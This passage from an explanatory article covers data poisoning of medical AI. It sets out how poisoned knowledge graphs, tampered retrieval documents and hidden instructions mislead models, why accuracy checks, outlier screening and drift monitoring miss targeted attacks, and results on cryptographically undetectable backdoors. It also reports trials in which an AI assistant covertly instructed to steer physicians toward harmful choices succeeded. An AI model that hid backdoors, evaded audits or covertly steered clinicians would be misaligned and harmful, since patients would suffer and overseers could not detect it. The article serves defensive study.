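$$\text{score}(u, r, v) = \sum_k u_k\, r_k\, v_k$$

where $u$ is the drug's list, $v$ is the disease's and $r$ is the list for the relationship, such as "treats". Training adjusts the numbers so that links in the graph score highly. The program then scores a disease against every drug, including drugs that no paper has linked to it, and ranks the results.

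One new link can change a rare drug's numbers a great deal, because the drug has few other links to keep them stable, while a well-studied drug has many. For the same reason, altering three records was enough to remove the arrow between travel and tuberculosis in the Chest Clinic network.

When the group added one false link directly to the graph, 48.2% of the promoted drugs rose to first place for the chosen disease, compared with 0.3% before. An outside adversary would have to create the link by publishing text that the software misreads. A single fabricated abstract was enough to move 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten. The false link did not have to connect the drug to the disease directly, so someone checking for a false claim about that pair might not find one.

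Rare and new drugs were easier to promote. A graph built from preprints, which authors post before peer review, was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers. Larger graphs with more kinds of information were harder to poison, but the attack still worked on one with 120,000 nodes when the filtering was light. Promoting a drug for every disease at once was much harder than promoting it for one.

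Strictly filtering out suspicious links greatly weakened the attack, but it also removed many genuine links and made the rankings less useful. Checking the papers themselves worked poorly, since 78.2% of the fabricated abstracts passed a strict GPT-4 filter and human evaluators could not easily tell them from real ones.

Scientists use these rankings to choose what to investigate, and they would normally read the evidence and run experiments before treating patients, so a high rank would not by itself lead doctors to prescribe a drug. The more immediate harm would be wasted research, or making a drug that someone wants to sell look better supported than it is.

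### Systems that look up documents

Many medical AI assistants now use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents for each question and give the relevant passages to the language model along with the question. Tampering with these documents can have a similar effect to data poisoning, though it isn't data poisoning in the strict sense because the model doesn't train on them. An adversary also doesn't have to wait for the next round of training.

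Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested systems that retrieve medical images and their attached reports. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, which newer versions have since replaced. The group added 40 false entries to each database, less than 1% of the total. The models often corrected obvious medical errors but tended to accept misleading reports on points where doctors could reasonably disagree, such as how severe a finding is.

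GPT-4o, an older model, correctly answered 67% of true-or-false questions about one set of chest X-rays without retrieval and an average of 90% with clean documents. In one test with poisoned documents, it answered 78% correctly, so a hospital that compared the poisoned system with the model alone would still conclude that retrieval helped. On another set of X-rays, where accuracy with clean documents was only 38%, the attack lowered accuracy by about one point.

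Some systems turn their documents into a knowledge graph before searching them, which gives an adversary another way to affect the answers. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), changing 60 of the 134,072 words in a non-medical collection reduced the accuracy of answers from 95% to 50%. *KEPo* (2026) reports that a different attack on such systems succeeded roughly 42% to 60% of the time on a medical collection. A retrieved page can also contain hidden instructions for the model. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a clinical review, such instructions are often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for systems already in use.

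Researchers have also planted false medical information on the open web. In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. The preprints contained obvious jokes, including thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it.

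The answers appeared within a few months of the posts, so at least some of these systems may have found the pages through a web search instead of learning about the disease in training. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers also cited the preprints as genuine in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper. Before the retraction, a knowledge graph built only from peer-reviewed papers could have included the invented disease.

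## Why do routine model checks miss poisoning?

Before using a model, hospital staff usually test it on patients who were not in the training data and screen the data for strange records. Once it is in use, they may monitor it for changes in performance. These checks catch many ordinary faults, but a targeted attack can pass all of them.

### Small groups barely affect overall accuracy

Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients, and poisoning cuts this to 40% for a group that makes up 1% of them. Overall accuracy falls by only half a point. On a test set of 2,000 patients, the standard error of the accuracy, which measures how much it varies by chance from one test set to another, is

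$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{2000}} \approx 0.0067$$

or 0.67 points, so the fall is smaller than the usual chance variation. The hospital would need about 14,400 test patients before half a point amounted to two standard errors.

Testing the old and new models on the same patients may not help much either. About 20 of the 2,000 belong to the poisoned group, and the new model gets about 10 more of them wrong. Those 10 errors would stand out if no other predictions had changed, but refitting a model usually changes many borderline ones. If the predictions for 50 other patients go from right to wrong and those for another 50 go from wrong to right, the hospital sees 60 new errors and 50 corrections, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

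The hospital would easily see the problem if it checked the affected group separately, because correct predictions fall from about 18 in 20 to 8 in 20. But it doesn't know which group to check. Thirty yes-or-no characteristics, taken two at a time, define 1,740 groups, and testing each at the 5% level would flag about 87 of them even if the model were sound.

Several attacks described earlier barely affected overall scores. Hiding values made one model ignore a predictor but lowered the model's accuracy only from 83.6% to 83.1%, and language models that wrote vaccine misinformation scored normally on medical benchmarks. Even a very large test set may not reveal a backdoor, because ordinary patients' records do not contain the trigger. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor by altering 0.1% of a collection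 of small photographs. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time, yet accuracy on unaltered test images was 94.1%, slightly higher than the 93.4% of a model trained on clean data.

### The test data may contain the same poison

Developers often create a test set by randomly splitting one file of records. If an adversary alters the file before the split, both parts contain false records, and the model scores higher on the test when it reproduces them.

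Suppose the adversary reverses a yes-or-no diagnosis for everyone in the 1% group. A model trained on these records learns the reversed diagnoses and scores 90% on the test set, both within that group and outside it. A sound model that is right for 90% of patients agrees with only 10% of the reversed diagnoses, so it scores 89.2% overall, and a hospital choosing between the two by test score would pick the poisoned model.

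Test data from another hospital would avoid this problem, but differences in patients, equipment and record-keeping also affect accuracy, so a lower score there would not be clear evidence of poisoning. Waiting to check the model against new patients' outcomes can also fail, because if doctors rely on the model when they record a diagnosis, the new records will tend to agree with it even when it is wrong.

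### Every false record can look ordinary

Outlier screening finds records that differ from the rest, such as a patient with an impossible blood pressure. It does little against an attack that changes how two features relate without making any single record unusual. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) call this associative poisoning in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*.

The earlier example of 100 smokers and 100 non-smokers shows how it works. The adversary records ten ill smokers as healthy and ten healthy non-smokers as ill:

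| Records | Smoker, ill | Smoker, healthy | Non-smoker, ill | Non-smoker, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 30 | 70 | 10 | 90 |
| Poisoned | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The poisoned file still has 100 smokers and 40 ill patients, so a check of each column finds nothing wrong. Healthy smokers and ill non-smokers are common, so no altered record stands out. But the illness rate is now 20% among both smokers and non-smokers, so the data no longer show a link between smoking and illness.

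In general, let $P_{11}$ be the share of patients with both features, $P_{00}$ the share with neither, and $P_{10}$ and $P_{01}$ the shares with only the first or only the second. The attack adds an amount $\varepsilon$ to $P_{11}$ and $P_{00}$ and subtracts it from the other two, which leaves the overall frequency of each feature unchanged. Mohus and colleagues prove that the features become exactly independent when

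$$\varepsilon = P_{01}P_{10} - P_{00}P_{11}$$

In the smoking example, $\varepsilon$ is −0.05, or ten patients fewer in each of the first two categories.

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on image generators, not clinical models. In each test, they compared ten generators trained on clean data with ten trained on poisoned data. In one set of generated faces, the correlation between high cheekbones and being male changed from −0.14 to 0.44, but neither feature became significantly more or less common. This attack replaced 58% of the training images, far more than most adversaries could control. In a test with another pair of features, the effect became statistically significant once the adversary controlled more than about 10% of the data.

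The attack on cheekbones also significantly worsened a standard measure of image quality. The paper argues that a real victim would be unlikely to notice without clean generators to compare against.

A hospital could check pairs of columns instead of single ones. A computer can quickly examine the 4,950 pairs in a table with 100 columns, but someone still has to decide which associations are suspicious. Mohus and colleagues suggest flagging unusually strong ones, but acknowledge that genuine associations can be stronger than planted ones. Flagging strong associations would also miss the smoking attack, which removes an association and leaves the pair of columns looking unremarkable.

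### Real change can look the same as poisoning

Hospital records change for many innocent reasons. Suppose a new lung clinic takes over the care of 22 ill smokers, so their records never reach the analyst. The analyst receives the same file as in the earlier example, where an adversary withheld those 22 records. No statistical test on the file can distinguish the two cases, so someone has to find out where the patients went.

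*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. For example, if a portable X-ray machine leaves a mark on its images and staff use it mainly for the sickest patients, the mark predicts severe illness. A model can learn to respond to that mark as it would to one planted by an adversary.

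Khaddaj and colleagues propose a detector that assumes the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They report that it works well in practice, but in medical data the strongest feature could be a genuine sign of disease.

Many hospitals monitor models for drift, meaning gradual changes in patients or in prediction accuracy. Esfandiari and colleagues note that this monitoring does not directly address poisoning, because many attacks leave measured accuracy unchanged. If monitoring raises an alarm, the hospital will usually refit the model, possibly on the poisoned records.

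### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose one batch of records in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of poisoned batches but also flags 2% of clean ones. For 100,000 batches, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 poisoned batches | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 clean batches | 1,998 | 97,902 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or 4.5%, are real. Staff would investigate about 21 false alarms for every real one, and they might reasonably stop taking the alarms seriously eventually. If only one batch in 10,000 were poisoned, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real.

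Catching every poisoned batch would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 4.8%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A hospital therefore needs to know how often a detector flags clean data. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that researchers test almost all defences only on backdoored models and do not report this rate.

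### What auditors cannot detect even in principle

Pichler and colleagues also prove that no detector can work against every possible attack unless the data are very simple. Their proof covers detectors that know exactly how clean records are distributed and must decide whether a data set contains poisoned ones. If a record can take infinitely many values, every such detector does no better than a coin toss for some combination of clean data and attack.

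If the number of possible records is finite, detection can work, but only with a large enough training set. The minimum size grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible records. A well-known table of heart-disease patients allows about 30 trillion different records but contains fewer than 1,000 patients. The theorem implies that a universal detector with an error rate of at most 10% would need at least 100,000 patient records. For photographs, the required number is impossibly large.

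Detectors that assume something about the attack are still possible, and several work well. But an adversary who knows the assumption may be able to design an attack that violates it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a more powerful adversary, the company that trains the model. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company could later sell customers advice on which few insignificant digits to change in their applications to get a loan approved. A contractor that trains a diagnostic model for a hospital would have the same opportunity.

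What an auditor can detect depends on how much of the model they can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes black-box auditors, who can only enter inputs and observe the outputs, from white-box auditors, who also see every weight in the model and all the training data.

The black-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any model. It assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse), as most of modern cryptography does. Under this assumption, the trainer can plant a backdoor and use a secret key to get any chosen output by slightly changing the input. Nobody with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ unless they have the key.

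The white-box result applies to two kinds of simple neural network, each with one hidden layer and random weights in the first layer. No efficient test can tell a backdoored network of either kind from a clean one, even with access to all the weights and training data. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve efficiently. The proof for the other assumes the same about finding a hidden group of connected points in a random graph. The trainer uses the correct data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses, so auditing every patient record would not reveal the backdoor.

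These theorems do not apply to a technician who can edit records but does not control training. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical tests can find traces of such attacks.

### Later work on undetectable backdoors

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 white-box result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Large clinical models do not fit this description. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to many more models, but relies on a method of disguising programs that is still far too slow for practical use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a more practical attack on modern networks. Defences that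 inspect the weights failed to stop it, but the paper does not prove that the backdoor is fully undetectable to a white-box auditor.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe a weakness in one of the 2022 white-box constructions and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing it out. The backdoor was undetectable, but someone without the key could manipulate the model even more effectively than someone with it. The paper's own construction gives the trainer an advantage over someone without the key. It applies to deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, provided the later layers meet certain conditions. The trainer again changes only how the random numbers are generated, not the training data.

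The secret lets the trainer change an input substantially while barely changing the model's output, which could produce a false negative. Unlike the 2022 backdoors, this one is hidden even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. Such an auditor could find pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output, but clean networks contain such pairs too. The difference is that the trainer of the backdoored network knows one in advance. A test may still have a small chance of distinguishing a backdoored network from a clean one, but this chance shrinks as the first layer compresses the input more.

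### When effective poisoning must be detectable

In apparent contrast, Esfandiari and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an attack that changes a model's prediction effectively can always be detected. Their test compares a suspect data set with one known to be clean.

Suppose an auditor has an X-ray with a suspicious mark and wants to know whether the suspect data taught a model to misread it. For each possible diagnosis, the auditor calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of reference records that fit the model at least as badly as this X-ray would with that diagnosis. A high value means the diagnosis is plausible. The auditor does this once with the clean data and once with the suspect data:

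| Diagnosis | p-value, clean data | p-value, suspect data | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Heart failure | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Healthy | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.05, only pneumonia is plausible under the clean data, and only "healthy" is plausible under the suspect data. No diagnosis is plausible under both, so the test raises an alarm.

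If both data sets were clean and independent, each set of plausible diagnoses would include the true one at least 95% of the time. Both would include it at least 90.25% of the time ($0.95^2$), so the two sets would have no diagnosis in common for at most 9.75% of patients. This calculation requires the records to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. Hospital records may not be exchangeable if patients or treatments change over time.

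The guarantee of detection depends heavily on the definition of an effective attack. To count as effective, an attack must target a diagnosis that is implausible under the clean data and make it the only plausible one under the poisoned data, so the two sets of plausible diagnoses cannot overlap. An attack that made the wrong diagnosis only the most plausible of several would not qualify at that threshold, although a doctor might still act on that diagnosis. The auditor also has to apply the test to an input that the attack affects, such as an X-ray with the trigger.

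The theorem covers only models that choose from a finite list of labels, so it does not apply to warfarin doses or estimated treatment effects. It assumes the adversary alters a fixed number of existing records, which excludes attacks that add or withhold whole records. It also excludes attacks on the loss function, the part of the training code that measures a model's errors. The theorem therefore does not cover most of the attacks on learned graphs and treatment effects described earlier.

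Esfandiari and colleagues tested their method on small photographs and images of traffic signs. Altering 0.01% of the photographs made the trigger work 97.6% of the time, and the test missed 6% to 7% of the images with the trigger. Altering the same share of the traffic sign images made the trigger work 88% of the time, and the test missed 27% to 44% of those with the trigger, depending on the threshold.

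None of the 500 clean photographs in the first test raised a false alarm, but 500 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a collection of 100,000 photographs, 10 of them poisoned, would produce about 500 false alarms.

### Why the theorems do not contradict each other

Goldwasser and colleagues study a trainer who can leave every record intact, so comparing suspect records with clean ones would find nothing. In the 2025 theorem, the adversary changes the records but does not control the training, and the auditor has both clean data and an affected input. Pichler and colleagues also consider changed records, but they don't require the attack to have altered any prediction, and they want a single detector that works for any clean data and any attack.

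*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains why an adversary who can only poison data has less power to hide a backdoor than one who controls training. The paper considers backdoors in which the model can learn the secret rule for recognising a trigger only from the labels of poisoned examples. If training plants such a backdoor, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with an equal number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same training procedure. The adversary therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

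Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on a single position, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both groups of models stayed at about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

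This limit does not apply to the undetectable backdoors of 2022, because the trainer plants them through the random numbers used in training or by changing the model directly. Kaneko's result also does not cover poisoned inputs that the adversary has optimised to carry information about the secret rule.

A defender can reconstruct the rule only with full access to the model and representative inputs with and without the trigger. Kaneko used an existing tool to search the model for likely triggers, and the search supplied good enough examples when the trigger was fairly simple. When the trigger required ten separate pieces of text to appear together, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. A hospital with no reason to suspect a backdoor would be unlikely to start such a search.

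## Do the experts who rely on a model notice?

When routine tests miss a poisoned model, the remaining safeguard is the professional who reads its output. Hospitals often assume that a trained doctor will recognise a wrong recommendation and overrule it. Researchers have tested this assumption in several randomised trials by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. Because they changed the advice rather than the training data, the trials show what can happen once wrong advice from a poisoned model reaches a doctor, but not how often poisoning would produce such advice.

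### An assistant that steers towards harm

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain and nerve conditions. The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases while consulting an AI assistant.

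Each physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing it. The model had instructions to steer the physician towards correct options in the aligned condition and towards harmful ones in the adversarial condition. Experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which harmful. The physicians faced 2,485 of these decisions, about 11 each.

| | Aligned assistant | Adversarial assistant |
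|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Other decisions | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

After adjustment, the rate of harmful decisions differed by 47 percentage points between the two conditions, with a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 51. More experience did not clearly protect physicians. Each physician worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between two groups cannot explain the result.

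Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it and 49 did. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation. Most of those who noticed a problem therefore seem to have taken it for an ordinary fault, and such a report would probably give a hospital no reason to look for an attacker.

The trial compares harmful steering with helpful steering, so it does not show how many harmful decisions the physicians would have made without an assistant. They also worked on written cases, without a patient in front of them or a colleague to object. The adversarial model had an explicit goal and could pursue it throughout a conversation, whereas a poisoned dosing formula only displays a wrong number and cannot respond if a doctor doubts it. The 49% figure is therefore a better guide to what a poisoned chat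 assistant might do than to the effect of a poisoned risk score.

### Planted errors and trained physicians

Physicians can also go wrong when the AI has no hidden goal. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. Ihsan Qazi led the trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically.

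The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted the AI.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case file. A physician could have caught this error by looking for the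 test result.

Physicians who had access to the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. They put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the flawed cases account for the whole difference, reasoning scores in those cases were about 28 points lower for the physicians with access to the flawed advice.

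The 20 hours of training were not enough to prevent the errors from doing harm. The trial was small, and it cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone took the course.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial with 111 junior medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no help, another had reliable explanations from a language model, and a third had explanations that sounded authoritative but were flawed.

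The misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it. Students who received misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so a supervisor who told them to ask for help whenever they felt unsure would have missed many of the errors.

### A biased model and its explanations

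One proposed remedy is to have the model explain its predictions, so that a doctor can see when it is relying on the wrong thing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

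Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. Half of them also saw explanations that marked the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%. These are the changes from that baseline, in percentage points:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
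| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

In the trial, the biased model lowered accuracy more than the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but this effect was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations might recover more than half of the loss or none of it.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some explanations highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A doctor who understood these explanations could have seen that the model was using a sign of old age to diagnose a lung or heart condition.

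This trial resembles data poisoning more closely than the others, because a model trained on poisoned records could learn this kind of false association for one group of patients. It also shows that wrong advice can mislead clinicians without any conversation or attempt to persuade them.

### Do doctors learn from what happens to their patients?

Doctors who follow bad advice may eventually see that their patients are doing badly. Aranzazu Vinas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute ran two online experiments, with 223 physicians in total, to test whether seeing this corrects the mistake. Khusainov (2026) describes the experiments in a Russian news report whose title translates as *Doctors Continued to Trust Mistaken AI Advice Despite Recovery Data*.

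The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug of unproven benefit. For each fictitious patient, an AI system first indicated whether the patient belonged to a group likely to respond well to the drug or one likely to respond poorly. The physician decided whether to prescribe the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

The physicians often kept following the AI's classification even though it was wrong and they could have discovered this from the outcomes. In one of the experiments, they also failed to recognise that the drug had no effect.

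One likely reason is that some patients recover without treatment. A doctor who gives the drug to nearly everyone in the "responsive" group will see many recoveries after treatment, but has few untreated patients to compare them with. The comparison is even harder in practice because outcomes may take months to appear and patients differ in many other ways.

### Physicians who held steady

The main contrary evidence comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Orson Xu at Columbia University. In the study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Each saw 12 cases, and the AI's prediction was wrong in two or three of them. Some physicians saw only the prediction and the model's confidence in it, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

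With AI assistance, the share of cases in which the physicians' first diagnosis was correct rose by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. The study also tested 623 members of the public on an easier task, telling melanoma from harmless moles. Written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong.

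Xu attributes the difference to how people use an explanation. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report, Xu says clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas non-experts use its explanation to form an opinion. The study offers some support for this, because 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

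However, without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not fall far. If the cases with wrong predictions were about as hard as the rest, accuracy could have dropped by only about 11 points even if the physicians had always followed the AI. The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, which could still lead to the wrong treatment for a real patient.

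The study separately measures deference, counting participants as deferential if all their correct answers were on cases that the AI also got right. This measure has the same problem. A physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of cases right would have about a three in four chance of missing every case the AI got wrong, and would then be counted as deferential.

The measure is more useful for comparing groups that did the same task. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. But after the physicians reconsidered their answers, those who had seen the AI's answer first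 were about as accurate overall as those who had not.

A study of ear infections, whose participants had more accuracy to lose, also suggests that expertise helps. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested primary care physicians and medical students on photographs of eardrums, with suggestions that the researchers had invented and attributed to an AI. Overall accuracy was 63%. Wrong suggestions generally lowered accuracy but did not mislead the most experienced physicians.

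### Why the results differ

Expertise alone cannot explain the pattern. The neurocritical care physicians made harmful decisions about half the time although they were working in their own field, while the primary care physicians, who were weak at the skin task, were barely swayed.

The kind of task may matter more. An experienced doctor can look at a photograph of an eardrum and see whether the suggested diagnosis fits. Choosing a treatment in intensive care means weighing many uncertain findings, so a doctor may find it harder to be sure that a suggestion is wrong. The decisions in that trial also came in sequence, so accepting a wrong diagnosis at one step could have made a harmful treatment look reasonable at the next.

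Conversation probably adds to the effect, because an assistant can emphasise some findings over others and respond when a doctor hesitates. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people, not clinicians, who consulted an AI adviser about purchases or emotional problems. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option raised the odds that people would prefer that option roughly five- to eightfold. Depending on the adviser and the kind of problem, between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 87% and 98% for a neutral adviser. A hospital that asked its doctors whether an assistant was useful would therefore learn little about whether it was steering them.

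None of these trials varied the task, the form of the advice and the doctor's expertise separately, so we don't know how much each contributes. The trials also differed in how often the AI was wrong. Doctors who notice several obvious errors may become suspicious of an AI, whereas a targeted attack leaves most of the model's advice correct.

A targeted attack could also be harder to notice than the wrong advice in these trials, which had to be clearly wrong for the researchers to score it. No finding in an individual patient would contradict the 49% chance of lung cancer that the altered Chest Clinic network gives a smoker with an abnormal X-ray. A doctor who treats a few dozen patients a year with a drug also cannot tell from experience whether its average effect is slightly helpful or slightly harmful. Doctors have to trust whoever produced estimates like these.

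### Alerts paid for by an opioid maker

Outsiders have already corrupted advice that doctors relied on. Practice Fusion supplied software for keeping patients' records, which could display an alert during a visit suggesting what the doctor might do next. In January 2020, the US Department of Justice announced that the company had admitted taking payments from an opioid maker in return for an alert designed to increase prescriptions of that maker's drugs. Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle the criminal and civil cases.

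The opioid maker, Purdue Pharma, had paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million for the alert. According to the Department of Justice, Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind such alerts, set the criteria for when they appeared, and sometimes draft the wording. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Purdue, which makes OxyContin, pleaded guilty later in 2020 to charges that included these payments.

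The pain alert ran from 2016 until 2019, and Bloomberg reported that it appeared about 230 million times. It displayed a question about the patient's pain, then a list of treatments that included opioids. The list would not have looked absurd to a doctor, because opioids are a legitimate treatment for some patients.

The scheme came to light through a federal investigation, not through complaints about the alert's advice. Prosecutors in Vermont demanded documents from Practice Fusion in 2017, and a grand jury subpoena followed in 2019. Prosecutors could prove the scheme because the company's records showed who had paid for the alert and why.

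The alert is a real example of the motive a supplier might have for poisoning a model, and of a corrupted recommendation remaining in ordinary use for about three years. It was not data poisoning, because people wrote its rules, rather than an algorithm learning them from patients' records.

### The DECREASE trials

In the second case, unreliable data did alter a statistical estimate. The DECREASE trials, led by Don Poldermans at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, tested whether beta-blockers, which slow the heart, protect patients during surgery on parts of the body other than the heart. The first trial, published in 1999, included 112 high-risk patients. Within 30 days, 34% of those who received standard care had died of heart problems or had a heart attack, compared with 3.4% of those who also took a beta-blocker.

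Later trials in the series also reported benefits, and researchers pooled their results with those of other trials in meta-analyses. Poldermans chaired the committee that wrote the 2009 European guidelines, which recommended beta-blockers before surgery for several groups of patients.

Erasmus dismissed Poldermans in November 2011, after an inquiry found scientific misconduct that included the use of fictitious data. Poldermans apologised for errors but denied acting deliberately. A second report, in 2012, found serious faults in the data of a later, larger DECREASE trial. The inquiry could not determine whether the first trial was sound.

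In 2014, Bouri and colleagues published a meta-analysis in the journal *Heart* that left out the DECREASE trials. In the nine remaining trials, which had about 10,500 patients, starting a beta-blocker before surgery raised the risk of death within 30 days by 27%. Most of those patients came from a single trial, POISE, which gave a high dose starting shortly before the operation. This increase may therefore not apply to patients who start on a low dose weeks earlier. New European and American guidelines that year were more cautious about starting the drugs before surgery.

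Some experts had noticed that the evidence conflicted. POISE reported more deaths among patients on beta-blockers in 2008, three years before the dismissal. But the trials had used different drugs, doses and starting times, and many cardiologists thought these differences explained the conflict. This explanation was reasonable, and nobody could have ruled it out from the published results alone. The inquiry found the problems by examining the study's own records.

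The DECREASE data affected the pooled estimate in a way similar to data poisoning. A small number of patients with extreme results pulled the estimate towards benefit, and doctors who followed the guidelines could not see this from their own patients. However, a meta-analysis is not a machine-learned model, and nobody has shown that the DECREASE data were an attempt to manipulate one.

### Has anyone poisoned a clinical model in use?

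There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an adversary poisoning the training data of a clinical model in use. Abtahi's scenarios are projections, and researchers invented the eye disease bixonimania as a test.

There are confirmed poisoning attempts outside medicine. In 2018, Elie Bursztein of Google said that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts within a few months to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. They reported large amounts of spam as legitimate mail, hoping the filter would learn from the false reports. Google was well placed to notice because it could see the sudden flood of reports and already knew that spammers were trying to get past the filter. If someone changed a few dozen entries in a hospital's records, the hospital would see no such flood and would not already know that anyone was trying to corrupt its model.

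The lack of confirmed medical cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. To confirm one, someone would have to suspect the training data, still have a reliable copy of the original records, and be willing to publish the result. But there is no evidence of hidden attacks either, and an adversary may have had little need for them. Practice Fusion's customer influenced prescriptions by paying for an alert, which required neither access to patients' records nor knowledge of machine learning.

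## How can a learned graph be audited?

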